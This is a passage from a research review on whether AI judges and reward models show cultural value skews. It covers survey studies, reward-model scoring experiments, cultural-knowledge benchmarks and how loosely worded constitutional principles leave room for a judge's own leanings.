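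On ethical norms, probably the topic closest to an AI judge's work, the models matched the human consensus on only a third to a half of the questions and agreed with one another less than people did. Match rates are not strictly comparable across topics, because chance matches are more likely on questions with fewer options. The prompts also named a country, so the results measure how well the models can represent a country's public, not the models' default values.

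### Which claims of skew are safe

The safest claim is that, over many questions, models' default answers tend to be closer to those of richer and more Western publics and to lean toward self-expression. This tendency appears across different developers, wordings and surveys, and random noise would not produce the same direction so often. Position biases could still contribute, but they would have to favour the same values across differently worded questions. The libertarian lean in free writing also suggests that the answer options are not the whole cause.

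A model's exact position is much less secure. Whether it is next to Finland or Australia can depend on the prompt's tone, the decoding method or the distance measure. Its stance on a single question is the least secure of all, unless it stays the same across wordings, option orders and free responses. One answer about divorce is therefore weak evidence of how the model would judge a response that recommends divorce.

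Evidence that survey answers carry over to other tasks is mixed. Didenko and colleagues report that on STONIC, a benchmark of value-laden scenarios, the median correlation between models' questionnaire answers and their free-text responses to situations was 0.04. They also cite Kovač and co-authors, who found a correlation below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task. Yet the audit of advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found the individualist lean that the surveys would suggest. A broad lean shared by most models may carry over even when a questionnaire cannot predict which values a particular model will favour in a particular situation.

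## The values of reward models

The third premise is that a model's leanings also show when it scores responses. A prompted judge outputs its choice in words, so answering a questionnaire resembles its usual task. A trained reward model outputs only a score, so it can't refuse a question about abortion or give both sides of an argument. Researchers can therefore study its leanings without some of the problems that affect questionnaires.

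### Turning scores into opinions

Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. All had done well on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. For each of 493 OpinionQA questions, Elle gave the reward model the question, the list of options and one of the options as the answer, and recorded the score. After repeating this for every option, Elle converted the scores into shares with a function called softmax:

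share of option i = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + … + e^(r_N))

Here r_i is the score of option i and N is the number of options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Elle treated these shares as the reward model's opinions and compared them with each group's answers using Santurkar and colleagues' formula.

Elle also used PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and co-authors in which people from several continents talked with language models and gave feedback on the responses. It records participants' traits, such as age, education, religion and region. Reward models also score responses, so PRISM is closer to their work than an opinion poll is. Elle measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance because PRISM's options have no natural order.

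On PRISM, similarity to the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Similarity varied more between reward models than between human groups. But the reward models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, and Elle considers this order the more important result.

On OpinionQA, the reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. A skew toward educated and wealthy people would have produced a different order. Adding a description of a group to the prompt had little effect.

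Elle used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how far the reward models agreed on the order. The correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of reward models was 0.67. Agreement was much higher on income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80) than on region (0.45) and education (0.42). The finding about low incomes is therefore more consistent across reward models than the finding about less-educated Southerners, which combines region and education.

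Elle argues that it matters when reward models rank groups in the same order, because training depends on relative scores, not absolute ones. But training uses the relative scores of responses, and two reward models can rank groups in the same order while scoring responses differently. One could be far from older Americans' views because it is too permissive about drugs, and another because it is too strict about privacy. Both would rank older Americans low, yet they would train models in different directions.

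### Whether flat scores explain the result

A reward model could also resemble poorer Americans without scoring any of their preferred answers higher. If its scores for the options are close together, softmax gives every option about the same share, and the formula then rates the model as closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread.

This can change which group a reward model is most similar to. In the earlier OpinionQA example, the first group mostly chose the first two options, and the second group mostly chose the last two. A reward model with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 has a similarity of 0.92 to the first group and 0.50 to the second. Dividing all four scores by 100 keeps the options in the same order but gives each a share of about 25%. The reward model's similarities are then those of the random model in that example, 0.75 to the first group and 0.83 to the second.

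Reward models differ greatly in the scale of their scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female. The average gap per occupation was 0.002 for ArmoRM and about 27 for Eurus. Softmax would turn the first gap into nearly equal probabilities and the second into a probability close to 1 for the higher-scoring sentence. Neither model was among Elle's seven, but a difference in scale could help explain why similarity on PRISM depended so much on the reward model.

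Direct evidence shows that flat answers affect OpinionQA results for models that answer questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports the drift toward random answers mentioned earlier, which appeared after correction for position bias. Its 25 questions came from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire on matters such as income and health insurance. Even GPT-4, the model closest to the American population, gave answers nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 questions.

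Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the exercise on the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models again appeared closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the American polls, these were people with low incomes among the income groups and moderates among the political groups. Both findings fit Elle's results, in which low-income people ranked high and people with extreme views ranked low. Flat scores would also lead models to rank the groups in the same order, since every flat model would be close to the same people.

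Elle did not test this explanation. A test would need to compare the real reward models with an imaginary one that gives every option the same score. If the imaginary model ranked the groups in the same order, that order would not be evidence of values. Elle did check whether the prompt's format mattered, using 265 combinations of reward model and format for one question, and found no significant change in how the options ranked. But the ranking can be stable even when the options have nearly equal shares, as the example shows.

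Flatness is probably not the whole explanation, because seven equally flat reward models would not have differed so much in their similarity to PRISM's participants. Some of the seven models tested must have had fairly distinct preferences. Still, Elle's result is weak evidence that reward models hold the opinions of poorer or less-educated Americans, and equally weak evidence that they lack a WEIRD skew.

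### Choices between two written responses

Checking which of two responses scores higher avoids the problem of scale, because dividing every score by 100 doesn't change the winner. It is also closer to how developers use a judge. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method with six judges. Two were trained reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The other four were prompted language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

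The researchers matched WVS statements with requests that people had written for PRISM, such as one asking whether family is important. For each request, GPT-4o wrote two responses that implied opposite views of the matched statement without mentioning it. The researchers then rewrote the responses in different styles and recorded which ones the judges chose when given no information about the user.

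On the ten questions that determine a country's position on the cultural map, all six judges tended to favour responses in which God was unimportant, national pride was low and authority deserved less respect. Overall, they leaned strongly toward secular values and moderately toward self-expression. This broadly matches the direction of the survey skew and conflicts with the idea that a reward model's preferences resemble the opinions of less-educated Southerners.

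The judges' preferences only partly match the skew in models' survey answers. The judges also tended to favour responses that expressed low satisfaction with life and little interest in political action, which count toward survival values on the map. They differed from one another on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. The disagreement on abortion and homosexuality is a real mismatch, because models' survey answers on those subjects are among the most clearly Western.

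The responses themselves may also have influenced the result. Ghate and colleagues note that the two responses were not always opposites, and that in some pairs one was just more neutral. A judge that favours neutral text could then appear secular whenever the religious response stated a firmer position. GPT-4o wrote both responses, and it may have written the secular one more fluently. Most judges also favoured longer, more formal and less readable text. In a contested pair, a difference in warmth or length could decide the label instead of a difference in values.

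The study included only two trained reward models, both from one developer, so it provides more evidence about prompted judges than about trained ones. It is still the more relevant of the two results for AI judges because it measured choices between whole responses.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

If a reward model has values, they could come from the preference labels it was trained on or from its base model, the language model that developers started with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the base model remains after that training.

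Their method, exhaustive token search, relies on a language model's fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and run the reward model once for every token, treating each as a complete response. Sorting the scores shows which one-word answer the reward model rates highest and which lowest. The method doesn't sample responses, so the decoding settings that greatly changed models' survey answers cannot affect the result.

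Earlier work with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answers were variations of "Love" for the model built on Google's Gemma and variations of "Freedom" for the one built on Meta's Llama. For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, using 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

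The study used a dictionary compiled by psychologists to group words by two broad concerns. Agency is the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Communion is the forming and keeping of relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". For a question about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect the reward models' values. The differences were medium-sized.

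Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models both favor communion words, which concern relationships, over agency words, but the Llama-based models do so less strongly. The ten answers that Llama-based models scored highest included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

### Tracing the difference to the base model

To find where the difference began, the team examined Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before they were trained as reward models. The probabilities these models gave to 82 nouns showed the same difference, both in the chat versions and in the original versions trained only to predict text.

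The team also calculated the reward that would turn one model into the other. Under the standard theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model raises the probability of a response exponentially with its reward. So for any two models, log q − log p acts as an implied reward, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to a word.

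This raw difference has a flaw. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other. The difference is 6.9, three times that of a word whose probability rises from 5% to 50% (2.3), although neither model would ever write the token. The team therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The common word now scores 0.63 and the meaningless token almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and recovered those words using the weighted score.

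In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of any word, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". The contrast held beyond these two small models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

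### How much preference data it takes

The ten leading reward models had different developers and training methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using identical data and settings and changing only the base model. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 preferences, then stopped narrowing without closing. During training, the Llama-based model's scores for words such as "marriages" and "families" rose, as did the Gemma-based model's score for "choice".

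Larger datasets reduced the gap further. The team tried four sizes of a second preference dataset, between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and concluded that mitigating the difference required about 100,000 or more. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others did not close even at the largest size.

Other developers' reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. Ordinary training might therefore need less data to close the gap.

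These experiments are good evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, at least on this one contrast. The labels were the same, so they cannot have caused the difference. This creates a risk, separate from label skew, for a public that writes its own principles. Even if every label matched the public's choice, the reward model would start with leanings from its base model. Those leanings would probably affect its scores most on requests unlike any in the labels.

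But the experiments do not show that the inherited values are Western, because Christian and colleagues compared reward models with one another and not with any human population. Agency and communion are also not clearly the same as Western individualism and the ethic of community. The Chinese model had the strongest lean toward communion, but Gemma and Llama differ in the same way and both come from American companies. Favoring communion also does not imply an ethic of community, since a model could call love the greatest thing in the world and still advise a daughter to ignore her parents.

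The team's results for moral foundations fit a WEIRD skew no better. A WEIRD reward model should favour words about care and fairness over words about loyalty, authority and purity. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked fairness and authority words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and purity words higher. Each family therefore leaned, relative to the other, toward words from both groups. For loyalty, authority and purity, the same family also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. This suggests that part of the difference comes from which words a reward model scores highly in any context, not from its values.

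Results for single-word answers may also not hold for a full letter of advice. Earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but nobody has shown that a Llama-based reward model would favour the daughter's independence more than a Gemma-based one would.

### Benchmark rank and social bias

Developers who want a less biased reward model might choose one that ranks high on a benchmark. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models that can score responses. Of the 24 with RewardBench results, 13 were dedicated reward models and 11 were chat models trained directly on preferences, whose scores have to be inferred from their probabilities.

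One of their tests used StereoSet, which gives a short context followed by a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation. Elle had used the same dataset and found that the seven older reward models did not all lean the same way. Two preferred stereotypes, while several were about as likely to choose the irrelevant continuation as a relevant one, which suggests that they could not do the task. The newer reward models had clearer preferences, but these differed by subject. The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a popular newer model, converted from log-odds to percentages.

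| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure of 49% looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. An average over many topics could hide a cultural skew in the same way, for instance if a judge favored the individual on questions about marriage and the group on questions about work.

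Models with higher benchmark scores were much better at tasks with a labelled right answer, such as recognizing the safer response (a rank correlation of 0.80 for the average of three such tests). They also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52, but not gender stereotypes, where the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant. In a separate test with male and female pronouns, the correlation was close to zero.

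Different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM was almost perfectly balanced between male and female pronouns, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. Reward models can't refuse to answer, but their scores can depend on wording as much as a chat model's answers do. On one set of paired moral judgments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the acceptable action 39% of the time without an instruction in the prompt and 99.6% of the time with one.

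Even the link between rank and racial or religious stereotypes mostly reflected which base models the high-ranking reward models used, and the link disappeared within a single family of base models. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, although the comparison is observational and newer families differ in many other ways. The datasets are also in English and reflect the social norms of their sources, so avoiding their stereotypes is not evidence that a reward model would judge as people in Nairobi or Jakarta would.

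## AI judges on culturally specific material

Most of the evidence on reward models comes from general questions, such as how important God is. Judges also have to compare responses about particular places, such as a speech for a wedding in Lagos or a story set in Jakarta. A judge can choose wrongly because it hasn't learned a local custom or because it has learned the custom but favors something else, and the preference label looks the same in both cases.

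### Telling ignorance from preference

Suppose someone asks for a short story set in an Indonesian city, and only one of two drafts mentions the pleasant smell of jasmine in the street. To Indonesian readers, jasmine suggests funerals and ceremonies, according to *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors. A judge that hasn't learned this association may pick the jasmine draft for its vivid detail. In the earlier example of the job abroad, by contrast, even a judge that has learned that many parents expect their daughter to wait for their blessing may pick the response that treats the decision as hers.

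Two further tests would help separate ignorance from preference. Researchers could first ask the judge about the custom without showing it any responses, then state the custom in the prompt and have the judge choose again. If the judge could not describe the custom and changes its choice once told, ignorance probably caused the first label. If it described the custom correctly and keeps its choice, preference is the more likely cause. A judge might also describe the custom correctly and still change its choice, either because it had not applied that knowledge the first time or because it treated the added sentence as an instruction.

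Gaps in a judge's knowledge can also skew its labels toward one culture. *JuICE* gives the example of a story set in Bangladesh that puts a character in a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A judge with better knowledge of coffee shops than of tea stalls may miss the mismatch. If its gaps are mostly about non-Western customs and it fills them with Western ones, its labels will skew Western even without a preference for Western values.

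Of nine studies that test AI judges on culturally specific material or in several languages, seven compare the judges with correct answers, documented norms or confirmed errors, so they mainly measure knowledge. Only two compare judges with people from different countries on questions that have no right answer. There is therefore the least evidence about preference, the subject of the third premise.

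### Cultural knowledge in reward models

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark built from 8,576 requests. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four subjects: everyday customs, values, safety and language (including idioms). The judge has to pick the one suitable response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

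The researchers produced the suitable responses by giving leading language models a reference text about the right culture, and the unsuitable ones by giving models a reference that didn't match it. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. The table shows the percentage of sets in which four judges found the suitable response. The average covers all ten languages.

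| Judge | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Vietnamese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (prompted) | 71.5 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 71.5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (trained) | 75.9 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (trained) | 77.5 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 71.0 |

Among the ten best judges, all seven prompted language models scored lower in English than their own average, while the three trained reward models scored higher than theirs. One possible reason is that developers train reward models largely on English preference labels. The requests differ between cultures, so the scores are better for comparing judges within one language than for comparing languages.

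On CARB, judges did best on safety and worst on values, where their scores also varied most between cultures. The value questions came from the World Values Survey, and the suitable response had to match the culture in question. A judge could fail such an item because it lacked information about what people in that country think or because it was biased toward a different view, and CARB's value scores do not separate these two causes.

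Many of the judges also relied on surface cues. Zhang and colleagues took 100 items about each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and edited the responses in four ways. One edit changed the custom but kept the name of the culture. The other three removed the culture's name, translated the response or rephrased it. A sound judge's score should change a lot after the first edit and little after the others. Three of the ten judges in this test, all high scorers on CARB, showed that pattern. The other seven judges' scores changed more after the surface edits, so these judges might reward a response for naming the right culture even if it describes the wrong custom.

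A reward model's CARB score also predicted how well a model trained with it did on cultural tests. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the copies' results, while their scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10%. But the copies' tests also mostly measured knowledge, so the experiment is evidence that a judge's cultural knowledge affects the model it trains, but leaves open whether its preferences do.

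### Errors that judges overlook

*JuICE* looks for errors that language models make on their own in long answers, whereas CARB's unsuitable responses contain deliberate mismatches. Its 44 annotators, native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, read 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, in English or in their country's main language. Two annotators and two language models independently marked the errors in each response. Human annotators then checked the marks, and the benchmark kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors of culture, language or logic.

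Ten newer or smaller models then searched the same responses for errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors (its recall), and 46% of the passages it marked were confirmed errors (its precision). The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.51 for Gemini. Language models had helped to find the errors, so recall on the errors that human annotators found is a fairer test, and no judge exceeded 48% on it. The judges were not necessarily half as good as people, because a second person reading the same text would also miss some of the errors the first person found.

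The judges were better at finding errors that they could check against facts. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of false statements about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a response left out essential cultural context. Even checking a claim against a known custom can miss an error. One response claimed that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automated check passed this claim because garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but Korean annotators said that no such desserts exist there.

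Some of the missed errors may have come from inattention rather than ignorance. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each error type, its recall rose from 34% to 39%. The gain was larger for errors that need cultural interpretation than for surface errors. But precision fell from 60% to 52%, so Gemma may have found more errors partly by marking more text.

*JuICE* doesn't show that judges understand American culture better than others. The kinds of error differ between countries, and *JuICE* warns against ranking cultures by the judges' scores. Many of the annotators came from universities, so the confirmed errors may be those that younger and more educated people notice.

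Judges agree with people more when the task is to apply a specific cultural standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time on whether a response fitted a documented norm. When they disagreed, the judges were usually stricter. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 250 items about cultural sensitivity in South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human labels on 89% of the items. These results suggest that judges can apply a norm they are given, but a public's principles rarely list every custom that matters.

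### The language in which a judge works

A judge's accuracy also depends on the language of the text. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the same exam questions in 15 languages and asked them to pick the correct answer from two options. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges scored close to chance. The amount of training text cannot fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese.

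The differences between languages were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. However, the questions were translations of an English exam, so they did not test knowledge of Swahili-speaking or Yoruba-speaking societies. A judge that struggles to read Yoruba will probably label Yoruba responses erratically, which adds noise but not necessarily a Western lean.

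Zhou and colleagues also had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. This may be because judges favour predictable text and English is the language they handle best. But one judge that the researchers examined closely still leaned toward English over Chinese when the two answers were equally predictable. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that two trained reward models favoured English when they scored translations of the same response. This preference is for a language rather than a set of values, so it should have little effect on labels when both responses are in the same language.

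Other work measures whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges correct answers in parallel translations, so that only the language differed. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) proposes a method that made judges' verdicts more consistent across languages. Consistency is a sensible goal for judging mathematics, but less so for judging manners, because the most respectful reply to a request may differ between Japanese and Spanish. A judge that applied American manners in every language would be perfectly consistent but would miss such differences.

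Research on judging in other languages is scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a November 2025 snapshot of a large archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mentioned AI judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data. Many of the 33 used a single judge, and checks by human speakers were often inadequate.

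### Preferences about images

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested preference using 626 generated images of food, clothing and architecture. Half were American and half Chinese, in matched pairs such as a celebratory meal in each country. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Tastes in these areas can differ sharply. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable.

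The annotators within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). Both groups recognized which culture the images came from, so they differed in their evaluations, not their knowledge. Six models that can read images, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then answered the same questions. The table shows the average gap between the models' ratings and each group's, in points on the scale.

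| Images | Gap from American annotators | Gap from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The models were closer to the Chinese annotators overall and much closer to them on Chinese images, though slightly closer to the American annotators on American images. A WEIRD skew would have made the models closer to the Americans overall.

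The models' leniency explains much of their lean toward the Chinese annotators. The models gave a rating of 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases, while the American annotators rated many of the Chinese images that low. A judge that rates nearly everything 3 or higher will agree with whichever group is more generous, which here was usually the Chinese group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on which images they chose. With images that Americans rated more generously, the same models could have appeared closer to the American annotators.

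Lee and colleagues argue that leniency is not the whole cause. Even when they told the models to answer as Americans, five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese annotators on Chinese images. But the models remained lenient under this instruction. On images that Americans had rated 2 or lower, at most 27% of the models' ratings were that low, so leniency could still explain the remaining lean. Showing the models five rated examples, one per point on the scale, did not make low ratings more common.

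Leniency matters less when a judge compares two responses, because it raises both scores. The difference between ratings of American and Chinese images is therefore a better guide to how a judge would choose. On average, American annotators rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, Chinese annotators rated them 0.85 points lower, and the models rated them 0.16 points higher. The models slightly favored the American images, but their average difference was closer to that of the Chinese annotators than to that of the American ones.

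There is weaker evidence of the models' cultural knowledge than of the annotators', because the models did not have to say which culture an image came from. Still, their ratings moved in the expected direction when they answered as Americans or as Chinese people, so they had some knowledge of both sets of tastes. Neither the prompt language (Chinese or English) nor the developer's country made much difference. The human comparison is narrow because all ten annotators were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures.

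### Text judges and annotators from 12 countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) make the most direct comparison for text. They recruited five annotators from each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Egypt, Germany and the United States. The annotators read short texts, mostly dialogues, set in their own country and decided whether the AI in them fully showed, partly showed or did not show a behaviour such as political bias or stereotyping.

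In one dialogue, a user blames an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The AI rejects the belief but helps the user record, for a doctor, the symptoms and a visit the user finds suspicious. The annotators had to decide whether this help endorsed the belief. The dialogue supplies most of the facts, so the answer depends less on outside knowledge than on what the reader counts as endorsement.

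Ayad and colleagues compared four judges with the majority answer in each country. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts a disagreement involving "partly" as a smaller error than a complete reversal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.63. The judges agreed most with annotators in the countries where annotators agreed most with one another. Agreement among annotators was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.36 in the United States and 0.10 in France, and the judges' agreement with Nigerians was also high. This pattern doesn't suggest a simple lean toward Western countries.

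Ayad and colleagues conclude that AI judges default to a typical view and vary less between countries than people do. But each country's annotators read different texts, so some of the variation between countries may come from the texts rather than the readers. The test was also entirely in English, and overall agreement among annotators was only 0.28. When five annotators disagree this often, adding one more can easily change the majority, which limits how closely any judge could match it.

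Neither preference test had judges choose between two written responses. Ghate and colleagues did use such pairs, but they measured which way the judges' preferences leaned, not how far those preferences were from a particular public's.

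## How written principles leave room for a judge's own values

A judge with a cultural lean could still label every pair as the public that wrote the principles would, if those principles settled every choice. The fourth premise is that the principles leave some cases open, and that the judge's cultural lean determines its labels in those cases. There is good evidence for the first part, but the evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

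### One principle, two publics

In the earlier example of a contested pair, a woman's parents oppose her taking a job abroad. One response treats the decision as hers and suggests how to tell them, while the other suggests waiting for their blessing. The judge applies the principle "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Suppose two publics have both adopted this principle. In the first, most people think that respecting an adult means trusting her to run her own life, so they believe that telling her to wait for permission is treating her like a child. In the second, most people think that an adult owes respect above all to her parents, so they believe that telling her how to break the news is treating her parents as an obstacle. Both readings fit the principle's wording, and neither public would want to change it.

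Suppose 80% of the first public would choose the response that stresses the woman's own choice, but only 25% of the second would. A judge that gives this response a probability of 85% is 5 percentage points from the first public and 60 from the second. A developer who examined only the principle, the pair and the judge would not see the skew, because all three are the same in both cases.

A pair can be contested even if neither public is divided. If everyone in the first public chose one response and everyone in the second chose the other, each public would find the case obvious. The people who wrote the principle might then never notice that its wording left the case open.

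### Why publics agree on open wording

Principles chosen by public vote are especially likely to be open to interpretation, because people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from American law to Constitutional AI. It points out that vague wording helps lawmakers reach a consensus, since each can vote for the meaning they prefer.

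The vote by about 1,000 American adults in Collective Constitutional AI seems to fit this pattern. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose principles and check whether models follow them. They took the 20 statements that drew the most agreement in the vote and the 20 that drew the most disagreement, and reworded each as an instruction to a judge.

"Choose the response that is most respectful" is among the 20 principles that participants agreed on most, but it leaves the case of the job abroad open. The 20 they disagreed on most include an instruction to put individual liberty above collective welfare, and another to put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Either of these would have given a judge some guidance on the case.

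### How more precise wording changes the case

Both publics would label the pair the same way under a precise rule such as "Choose the response that advises adults to get their parents' agreement before moving abroad". But the second public would probably adopt this rule and the first would reject it.

The precise rule also doesn't help with a daughter who wants to marry against her parents' wishes, or a son who wants to leave the family shop. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that lawmakers can never write rules that cover everything, because they can't foresee every situation or what they would want in it. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it may or may not exclude bicycles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies Hart's argument to the principles that developers give models.

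A rule could instead name whose standards count, such as "Choose the response that people in the user's community would find most respectful." This turns a question of values into one of fact. A judge with American leanings could label the pair correctly if it had learned what the community thinks and set its own leanings aside. The main danger would then be ignorance, which caused many of the errors judges made on culturally specific material.

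Anthropic's constitution contained four rules of roughly this kind. One was to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience, and another was to do the same for people from less industrialized, less rich or less capitalist cultures. These rules specify an audience, but it is very broad. People in Lagos, Seoul and Buenos Aires might disagree about the job abroad as much as the two imaginary publics do.

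If the public that wrote the principles is Western, the judge probably leans the same way, so the label skew should be smaller, though not necessarily zero. Kirgis found that models gave loyalty and authority less weight than Americans did, so a judge might exaggerate an American majority's view. If 65% of an American public favoured the woman's own choice and the judge favoured it 95% of the time, the labels would still differ from the public's views by 30 percentage points.

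### Where a model gets the meaning of a word

Hart thought judges have to make a fresh choice, guided by social aims, when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case. His critic Ronald Dworkin thought they should choose the reading that fits past decisions and shows the law in its best moral light, drawing on the political morality of their community. On either view, the outcome depends on whose aims or morality the judge uses, and human judges usually belong to the society whose laws they apply.

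Caputo argues that a language model takes the meaning of a word like "justice" or "fairness" from the way people used it in the model's training data, much of which comes from the internet. He cites work by Kundu and co-authors, who trained a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity. A model may interpret such a general principle through the perspectives best represented in its data, and developers may find this hard to detect before release.

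If this is right, a judge's interpretation of "respectful" depends on a particular culture's use of the word before the judge sees any responses. A model that learned the word mostly from English writing would apply it partly as English speakers online do, even when Kenyans wrote the principle.

Caputo supports his claim by argument rather than measurement, and survey evidence complicates it. He describes models as reproducing the majority view in their training data, but several models' survey answers lie outside the range of human populations. A judge's reading of "respectful" may therefore not match any majority's, but it could still differ from that of the public who wrote the principles.

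Caputo also argues that a single AI judge may apply the core meaning of a principle more predictably than a group of people would, but that people with different backgrounds may cover more of what the principle can mean. In the example above, a group of labellers from the second public would probably include some of the quarter who favoured the woman's own choice, while an AI judge that always picked the majority's response would leave their view out.

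### Five models and 56 rules

A study by He and colleagues measured how often models interpret the same rule differently. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as rules for a single response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models acted as judges: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each judge read real English conversations between people and a chatbot and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot had complied with the rule.

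On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and the other about showing a desire only for humanity's benefit.

One dissent among five judges is a low threshold for disagreement. If each judge departed from a shared verdict at random 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half of the conversations. But a dissent in 85% of conversations would take a rate of about 32%, so occasional slips cannot explain the results for the two worst rules.

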